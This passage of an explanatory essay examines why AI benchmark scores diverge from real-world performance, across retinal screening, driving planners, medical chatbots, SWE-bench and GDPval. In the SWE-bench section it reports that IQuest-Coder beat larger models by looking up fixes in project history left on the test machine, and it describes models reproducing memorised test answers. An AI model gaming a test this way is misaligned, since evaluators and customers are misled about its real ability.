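| Messidor-2 (2016) | Majority of seven ophthalmologists | 0.2% |
| Adjudicated EyePACS images (2017) | Retinal specialists | 7.4% |
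| Thai stored images (2019) | Program or local grader | 15.3% |
| Thai clinics | Program | More than 20% |

The judges and their standards differed, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, a quarter of the development images that ophthalmologists had checked for quality were not "fully gradable", so a refusal rate of a fifth in a busy clinic should not have been a great surprise. A buyer who looked only at Messidor-2 would have had no warning of it.

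There are good reasons to leave unreadable images out of a sensitivity figure. Scoring requires a right answer, and nobody can tell from a black photograph whether the eye is healthy. A program that gives no result for such a photograph is also safer than one that clears the patient. But the patient still needs an answer, so a clinic has to know how often the program will give no result and what happens next. The second analysis by Gulshan and colleagues was therefore more useful for planning a clinic, although reviewers usually repeat the higher figures.

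As part of the solution, the researchers changed the study's rules (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Eye specialists began to review the unreadable images together with the patient's records, and the clinics stopped referring those patients automatically. This saved some patients an unnecessary journey without any change to the program.

The program also had benefits. Previously, a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist elsewhere to read the photographs, while the program could in principle give a result within ten minutes. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

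### Accuracy on live patients

A prospective study ran alongside the field research. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. The program gave its result immediately, and a regional retina specialist then checked every image as a precaution. A separate panel of retina specialists adjudicated the reference standard.

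For vision-threatening disease (severe retinopathy or worse, or macular edema), the program was right 94.7% of the time and the regional specialists 93.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The program caught more of the disease, with a sensitivity of 91.4% against 84.8%, and its specificity was nearly the same (95.4% against 95.5%).

In the earlier Thai test on stored photographs, the program had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 98.2% for nearly the same target. On live patients, sensitivity fell by about two points and the false alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 4.6%. Some of this change may not be real, because the two studies built their reference standards differently and one counted images while the other counted patients. Even if all of it is real, it is much smaller than the fall in the first Epic sepsis model's AUC.

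The program tested in the Thai project was useful. In the published results, it found more vision-threatening disease than the specialists who checked it, and its accuracy on images it could read largely held up in a new country and on live patients. Some later accounts describe the project as a failure, which is hard to reconcile with these results. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, for example, image-quality problems halted the study and the system "performed poorly". The problems in the clinics came mostly from slow connections, which no archive of photographs could have revealed, and from unreadable images, which the main test had excluded by using only "gradable" ones.

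The prospective study did not settle whether the program has practical benefits. In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) describe several supposed advantages, including better attendance at follow-up appointments and less work for human graders, as "implied but unproven". They also point out that retina specialists checked the program in the study, while the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists. A clinic that paired the program with those graders might get different results. The study sites referred 31.5% of patients because of retinopathy, macular edema, poor eyesight or unreadable images, and each of those patients needs a doctor with time to see them.

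### Wider use

The largest reported deployment is in India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports more than 600,000 patients screened in the state of Tamil Nadu. Google's system, ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), has European approval. Its developers had trained it partly on images from Indian hospitals, so in this respect India was an easier test than Thailand.

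The number of patients screened is evidence that hospitals find the system practical, but it doesn't measure how often the system is right. The partners therefore set out to evaluate its accuracy again after about 600,000 patients. They reasoned that performance could change if there were changes in how clinics took photographs, how cameras were calibrated, or which patients were screened. According to *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*, Google's account of the first 200,000 or so screenings included the lesson that results on a computer don't necessarily match results in real use.

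*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* explains that screening in poorer countries often takes place in medical camps or public spaces, where field workers with little training use handheld cameras and don't dilate the pupil. Earlier research had found that these conditions cut the share of gradable images by about 20%. A programme that bought ARDA because of its hospital results and used it in such camps might therefore find that the system refused many more images, even if it read the rest just as accurately.

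The makers of IDx-DR, a competitor, tested it in the kind of clinic that would use it. Its main trial involved 900 patients at ten primary-care sites and found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*. Both figures are below Google's from 2016, but they don't show that IDx-DR is the worse product, because Google's came from stored images that a panel had already sorted for quality. The FDA cleared IDx-DR in 2018, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics now have it.

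In England, researchers have evaluated automated grading on 20,258 consecutive screening episodes. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that such systems could take over the first round of grading at an acceptable cost, with people assessing every positive result and rechecking a random 10% of the negatives. Without the recheck, nobody would review patients whom the system had wrongly cleared. If a programme clears 18,000 patients and finds no missed disease among 1,800 rechecked at random, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 600 of the cleared patients have disease that a human grader would have caught.

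*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most of the evidence on AI retinal screening still concerns diagnostic accuracy, and few trials have measured what happens to patients. Screening is meant to prevent blindness, but a correct referral does that only if the patient goes to the clinic and someone there can treat the eye. Yuan and Lee doubt that every health system using these programs has enough specialists to treat the patients referred.

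## When the system's answers change the next input

Google's retinal program assessed each photograph independently. Its result for one patient had no effect on the next patient's eye, so stored photographs could stand in for new ones. In many other systems, each output affects the next input. A car that steers slightly wrong has a different view of the road a moment later, and a patient who gets a confusing answer from a chatbot asks a different second question than they would have after a clear one.

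For such systems, recorded inputs can mislead even if they are a perfect sample of the past. A driving log that covers every road in a country and every kind of weather still contains only the views that followed a human driver's steering. Collecting more logs of human driving doesn't add the views that would have followed the system's steering.

### A car that drifts 20 cm

Suppose a human drives down the middle of a lane while a camera records the view. A developer later shows a steering program the first image, and the program picks a steering angle that would put the car 20 cm to the right of the human's path after one second.

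In an open-loop test, the inputs stay the same whatever the system answers. If a driving program's steering would put the car 20 cm too far right, the developer records the error and shows the program the next recorded image, which the camera took from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the system's answers affect its next input. After the same error, the next image shows the road from 20 cm further right, and the program has to steer from there.

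Two driving programs can have the same average open-loop error of 20 cm but differ in whether they keep the car in its lane. A 1.8 m wide car centered in a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side. A program that drifts another 20 cm to the right every second leaves the lane after a little over four seconds, while one that alternates between drifting 20 cm right and 20 cm left each second can stay in it indefinitely.

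A program that learned only from good human driving may do even worse than drift steadily. Few of its training images show the road from 60 cm off centre, so it is likely to steer worst when it most needs to correct itself.

### How small errors compound

Training a system to copy an expert's actions is called imitation learning. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed how mistakes can add up when the learner's actions affect its later inputs. Let *e* be the learner's error rate per step on the expert's own path, and *T* the number of steps. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of steps off course would be *eT*. Ross and Bagnell showed that this number can instead grow with *eT*².

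With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 20, an open-loop test suggests 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 bad steps per trip. The worst case is 0.01 × 20² = 4, twenty times as many.

Suppose the learner makes all its mistakes on the first of a trip's 20 steps. It gets that step wrong 20% of the time and copies the expert perfectly on the other 19, so its average error rate is still 1%. In the closed loop, a wrong first step could leave it off course for all 20 steps, which would average 0.2 × 20 = 4 off-course steps per trip. The log doesn't show this risk, because every recorded second step follows a correct first one.

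If the errors are spread evenly, the first one usually comes later and does less damage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the expected cost for a learner that never recovers:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1)$$

The first part, *e*(1 − *e*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>, is the probability that the first mistake comes at step *t*. The second part is the number of steps from there to the end. For 20 steps the total is about 2.

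| Steps | Cost suggested by the log | Back on course within three steps | Never recovers, errors spread evenly | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | at most 0.6 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | at most 1.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | at most 3 | 37.2 | 100 |

The worst case doesn't arise if the learner can recover. If each mistake loses at most three steps, the total loss is at most 3*eT* steps, which grows only in proportion to the trip's length. A car 20 cm off centre can usually steer back, but one that has taken the wrong motorway exit needs longer. The worst case also doesn't arise when an answer has no effect on the next input, as with photographs of different patients' eyes. For those systems, an open-loop test doesn't miss any compounding errors.

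Training can also be improved by having an expert show the learner what to do in the situations the learner itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a method of this kind performs well on the inputs it brings about. The assumptions matter because, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, access to such an expert brings no improvement over plain copying in the worst case, where the learner cannot recover from a mistake even with advice. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) therefore looks for a remedy in the structure of the task or in a different way of collecting data.

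### Steering error and completed trips

The theory describes only how bad things can get. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how bad they usually are in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained 45 neural networks to steer, varying the training data, network size and training method, and tested each at 11 stages of training. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes. The open-loop test compared the networks' steering with the expert's on recorded drives. The closed-loop test consisted of 25 trips. The main results come from a town and weather that the networks had not seen in training.

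With recordings from one forward-facing camera, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 trip in 25 and the other completed 14 in 25.

Codevilla and colleagues also examined two driving models with similar average errors. One drove well, but the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A turn takes a few seconds, so even a large error during one hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

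Two changes to the recordings made the open-loop test more informative. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments when the researchers disturbed the steering and the expert had to recover. It rose to 0.77 when they added two cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. Both changes add views like those from a car that has gone off course, which ordinary logs lack.

The correlation of 0.39 may make the open-loop test look slightly worse than it was, because the analysis kept only the half of the networks with the lower errors, and correlations usually shrink when the candidates are more alike. The figure is still relevant to a buyer, who also chooses among the better candidates. In 12 comparisons between similar networks, the one with the lowest squared error was the best driver in only 6. The network that did best on a measure that ignored steering errors smaller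 than a tenth of the expert's steering angle was the best driver in 10.

### Planners that change places

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a stronger mismatch using nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. They compared planners, programs that receive the positions of the road and the other vehicles and decide where the car should go. The open-loop score measures how closely the planner's intended path for the next eight seconds matches the human driver's. For the closed-loop scores, the planner drives for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react according to a simple rule. All scores run from 0 to 100 and cover 1,118 scenes.

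| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, then learned) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

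Among the first six planners, the three with the best open-loop scores have the worst closed-loop scores. IDM, a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead, came last at matching the human driver but drove better than every purely learned planner.

In one scene, PDM-Open chose the same lane as the human driver, but its small errors compounded until it left the road. IDM drove safely in a different lane, but the open-loop test scored it poorly because the test treated the human's driving as the correct answer.

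PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that the open-loop score can change while the driving does not. Dauner and colleagues built it by adding a small network to PDM-Closed that adjusts the planned path after the first two seconds to look more human. The simulator's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the car drove just as before, but the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. In another experiment, they cut IDM's acceleration to a tenth of the default. Its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score in reacting traffic fell from 77 to 54.

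The closed-loop scores have their own problems. The reacting cars follow a version of IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, warns that this may favour IDM as a planner. The advantage can't be large, because IDM scored almost the same in replayed traffic. PDM-Closed also chooses among 15 candidate paths using a formula much like the benchmark's scoring formula.

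The traffic isn't realistic in either version. Replayed cars ignore the test car, and Dauner and colleagues describe the reacting ones as unrealistically passive. Even the human's own path scored only 80 among the reacting cars, though partly because the controller didn't follow paths exactly. A closed-loop test in a simulator therefore has to assume that the simulated reactions are like the real ones.

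### Good scores without looking at the road

Some models have matched human drivers' paths without any view of the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small network the car's past path and speed but no camera images. The network's average path error on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, was about 20% lower than that of models with cameras.

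The past path is a strong hint, because a human drove it. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed it and kept only a driving command and the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle (the direction it points in). They compared their model with two well-known camera-based ones, UniAD and VAD. The last column of the table gives the share of planned paths that hit the edge of the road.

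| Model | Average path error | Planned collisions | Hits road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Part of the explanation is that 73.9% of the recordings show the car driving straight, where carrying on as before is usually right. But the car's motion also reflects the human driver's decisions. If the driver saw a pedestrian and began to brake, the braking is already in the input, and a model can predict the stop without detecting the pedestrian. When the model drives on a live road, no human brakes first, so the input lacks that hint. The first Epic sepsis model may have benefited from a similar hint when a doctor had already ordered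 a blood culture.

A driving model that has cameras may barely use them to plan its path. When Li and colleagues fed the driving model VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything around it, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they gave it a false speed of 100 metres per second, its paths became wildly impractical.

The road-edge column did expose the blind model, which hit the edge almost twice as often as UniAD with the same motion data. This supports the argument in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) that open-loop tests aren't meaningless, and that the problem is the choice of test data and measures. Li and colleagues add that recordings have real camera images and complex traffic, which simulators struggle to reproduce. These are good reasons to keep open-loop tests for finding faults and comparing designs. But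 no measure on a recording can show what the car would have encountered after leaving the human driver's path.

### Newer tests on recorded drives

Recent log-based tests no longer ask whether the system copied the human. In NAVSIM, the system sees recorded images and plans a path for the next four seconds. The test then simulates the car following that path among the recorded traffic and calculates a score:

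$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

*NC* stands for causing no collision and *DAC* for staying on the drivable area. A serious failure on either reduces the score to zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress. A planner loses no points for choosing a different lane from the human driver if its path is safe and moves the car forward.

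In the first version of NAVSIM, the recorded traffic doesn't react to the system, and the system plans only once, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts it as an open-loop test with simulation-based measures. The second version adds a follow-up stage with artificial images that depend on what the system did in the first stage, which moves the test partway to a closed loop.

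Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight systems on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, and the two tests ordered 25 of the 28 pairs of systems the same way. On a separate set of seven systems, plain path error predicted closed-loop performance poorly. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where a perfect predictor would have reached −1, but the figures in their table give about −0.14.

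That is real progress in ranking systems, though eight is a small sample. It helps less when approval depends on a fixed passing score. SafeDrive scored 91.6 on NAVSIM and SparseDriveV2 scored 92.0, but in the closed-loop test SafeDrive completed 42% of the routes without an infraction and SparseDriveV2 completed 70%. Both would have been approved with any NAVSIM passing score up to 91.

SafeDrive had the best results of the eight systems for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, yet it came fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously and lost points for slowness. This is doubtful, because they also say the scoring protocol reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the systems that moved ahead of it in the closed-loop ranking.

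They have other suggestions, which they don't test. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses little in NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and have to wait through the red. Cutting in front of another car can also look safe on a recording, because the recorded car doesn't react.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, got a less encouraging result. They ran 82 versions of a driving model on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The two measures that Codevilla and colleagues had designed to predict success had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with a driving score that combines distance completed and infractions.

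Aich and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors where the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by running the model several times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and checking how much its answers vary. This raised the correlation to 0.69, higher than the NAVSIM score's. Measuring uncertainty with several separately trained models raised it to 0.80, which still leaves more than a third of the variation in driving unexplained. On a remote-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza, unweighted error predicted the driving score better than weighted error did.

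These two studies don't necessarily conflict. One compared eight designs from different teams, and the other compared many versions of a single design, some of which the researchers had degraded on purpose. Wang and colleagues also cite a report from the self-driving company Waymo, which found a regular relationship within one family of models between error on recordings and the rate of closed-loop failures as data and computing power grew. The relationship did not hold for other designs. A log-based score is probably most informative about a new version of a system whose earlier versions have been through both kinds of test.

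### People who ask a chatbot for medical advice

When the system is a chatbot, a person reacts to its answers, and no equation of motion predicts what people will type. Many tests of medical chatbots, including some that doctors grade, avoid this problem by supplying a complete question or conversation in advance.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised study, led from Oxford, of what happens when members of the public question LLMs. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best of five actions for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider.

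The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine that they were the patient. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chat models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, choosing an action and naming the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses.

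The models also received the full scenarios directly, without a person in between.

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chats with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The difference between their choices of action and the control group's was within the range of chance. But the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the model users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

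Roughly half of the loss happened before the model had named any relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out important details, and the person added further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. When two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

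The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a right answer. Conversations contained an average of 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

An incomplete first message is an input shift unrelated to feedback, and a developer could catch it by testing on messages that real patients had written. The patient's later messages do depend on the model. For example, the model may or may not ask about a stiff neck, which affects what the patient writes next. A stored conversation contains only the replies that someone gave to a different assistant.

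One remedy is to simulate the person using the system. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real people.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard, so a tester could not correct its results just by subtracting a fixed difference. For choosing an action, each extra percentage point among simulated patients corresponded to only 0.20 to 0.33 of a point among real ones, depending on the model. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

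The simulated patients were too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten attempts or in none. Real people differ in what they mention and how they ask. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seemed to hold back information to check the model's answer. A language model given the whole scenario probably does these things less often, though the study didn't test whether this explains the similarity.

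Models' scores on exam questions were also a poor predictor of how well people did when using them. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical licensing exam questions that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right.

The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to read a long answer. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, with models that are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it's unclear whether users would benefit, so the percentages shouldn't be read as failure rates for current chatbots. They recommend testing with real people before any deployment, first on written scenarios, where bad advice harms nobody, and then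 under increasingly realistic conditions.

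## Current AI test sets: software repairs, office work and health advice

AI companies still release new models with scores from fixed test sets, most of which involve no live user. As with earlier tests, a model can pass the best-known sets and still work poorly in practice, although each set partly reduces this problem. In SWE-bench, a model repairs faults in open-source software. In GDPval, it produces reports, spreadsheets and other office documents. HealthBench tests a model's replies in conversations about health, and ClinEdge tests its reading of real patients' scans.

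| Test set | Source of inputs | Judge | Expert agreement | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Closed issues from 12 open-source projects | The projects' own automated tests | Maintainers accepted 68% of human fixes that their projects had already adopted | They would reject about half of the AI fixes that pass |
| GDPval | Tasks that professionals wrote from their own work | Professionals comparing documents blind | 71% | The prompt supplies all the context |
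| HealthBench | Mostly invented conversations | An AI model applying doctors' criteria | Doctors gave the same verdict on 77.5% of cases | Nobody replies to the model's answer |
| ClinEdge | 32 hard cases from real patients | One surgeon, checked by 19 other doctors | Not reported | No doctor took the same test |

The agreement figures measure different things, so they don't show which test has the best judges. A maintainer decides whether one fix is good enough, while a GDPval grader decides which of two documents is better.

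### From closed issue to coding task

When someone reports a fault in an open-source program, programmers call the report an issue. A developer submits a fix, usually with tests to check it, as a pull request. If the project's maintainers approve the request, they merge it into the program's code and close the issue.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses closed issues from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the issue was fixed, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests. A program then runs the tests that failed on the old code, to check that the issue is fixed, and tests that already passed, to check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

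Tests, rather than a panel's vote, determine whether an answer is accepted. They reflect the judgement of a developer who wrote them to check one particular fix and had little reason to allow for others. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the tasks where this caused problems. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

Many faulty tasks got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

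In 35.5% of cases, the tests required details that were not in the issue. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name failed. In 18.8% of cases, the tests checked for extra features. One pull request had fixed three issues at once, but the model was given the description of only one.

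The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Three engineers had approved each of the 82 tasks in 2024. When a test requires a particular function name, that name probably looks natural beside the original fix, and the fault becomes obvious only when a good fix with a different name fails.

Faults of this kind make a model look worse than it is. If nobody could pass the 82 tasks, even a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. When the audit appeared, the best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the tests may explain the slow progress as much as the models do.

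### Memorised answers

Some models passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly requested in the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework the task came from.

Test-set memorisation, which many researchers call contamination, means that a model's training data included a test item or its answer. Tests built from public records of past work are especially prone to it, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public material.

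OpenAI used GPT-5 to check whether three other models had memorised the tasks. GPT-5 had each task's description, human fix and tests, and questioned the models for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the material. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, gave details of the description and the human fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. GPT-5's questions could have leaked the answers, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaks.

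OpenAI doesn't estimate how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised or how many points this was worth. The effect could be large. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the tasks and can solve a share *a* of the rest, then

$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)\,a$$

With *m* at 20% and *a* at 60%, the score is 68%. A company that uses the model on its private code, none of which the model has memorised, gets 60%.

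### A replacement with similar faults

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on that set's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company withdrew its recommendation because a second audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any faults in those tasks. The Thai study of stored retinal photographs had a similar weakness, because its specialists mostly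 checked the images on which the program and the grader disagreed.

This time the auditors also counted tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the set, and the agents in 4.1%. A broken task can raise a score as well as lower it, and the two effects can cancel. Suppose a model correctly fixes 350 of 500 bugs, but strict tests reject 40 of the correct fixes and weak tests accept 40 bad ones. The model still gets the correct score of 70%, even though 80 of the 500 results are wrong.

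The engineers found that another 24.7% of tasks had strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. If no model could pass any of these, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Some models must therefore pass tasks whose instructions don't give all the necessary information. They may be guessing what the hidden tests check, or may have memorised it. In its February audit, OpenAI had also found some memorised material from SWE-bench Pro, though much less, and no model could reproduce a whole fix.

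Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. An AI agent needs a scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools and controls its steps. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, changed only the scaffold and moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A customer who runs the same model in a different scaffold is therefore using a different system from the one tested. The Decoder also reports that IQuest-Coder, another model, beat much larger ones by looking up the fixes in the projects' later history, which was still on the test computer.

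Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the set "Flawed".

### What the maintainers would accept

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI fixes to 95 issues. Five models wrote the fixes, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know which fixes came from AI, though they may sometimes have guessed.

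METR also gave the reviewers 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. Without the human fixes, a reader would have blamed the models for every rejection. The MYCIN team learned the same lesson when its specialists couldn't reach 90% either. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

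After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests, compared with about 35 points without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

The adjustment is imprecise. The 68% human rate comes from only 47 fixes, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A raw score of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers reject good AI fixes as often as good human ones. But a difference of 24 points is too large for these problems to explain, and it appeared in all three projects.

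Many rejections were about code quality, such as wordy code or a style the project doesn't use. In more serious cases, the fix broke other parts of the program, or passed every test without solving the reported problem.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and newer models may do better. The figure of "half" may therefore change, but a score of 60% still doesn't mean that a model can handle 60% of a project's issues on its own.

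METR found little sign that the tests were too strict. The maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed fix on only one. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be right, despite the apparent conflict, because a model can write a bad fix for a task that also has a faulty test. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and METR did not pick the 31 fixes at random.

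### Office work with a complete brief

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) arguably resembles ordinary jobs more closely. OpenAI chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of America's gross domestic product, and 44 occupations within them that people do mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the document the professional produced in response. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

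The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Graders from the same occupation see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled documents, and rank the documents from best to worst. One comparison takes over an hour. Graders may still recognise which model produced some of the documents, since those from OpenAI's models often used em dashes and those from Grok occasionally included its name.

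Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. If ties are rare, two graders choosing at random would agree about half the time, so a rough kappa is (0.71 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.42. That is well above the 0.18 of MYCIN's judges but still leaves a lot of disagreement. An automated grader trained by OpenAI agreed with the human graders 66% of the time.

In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was new, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) was discussing a win rate of 70.9%.

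A win rate can differ from the share of tasks done properly, because a document can beat the professional's and still contain an error, or lose and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of them, the new experts preferred GPT-5's document. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, for example because the document insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

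GPT-5 won outright in 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If 3% of its losses were catastrophic, up to 18 of every 1,000 documents would be catastrophic failures. Each would count the same in the win rate as a loss over a slightly untidy spreadsheet.

Someone therefore has to check the work. On the 220 tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. Reviewing its document took a professional 109 minutes. If the professional redoes the task whenever the model's version isn't better, the expected time is

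4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

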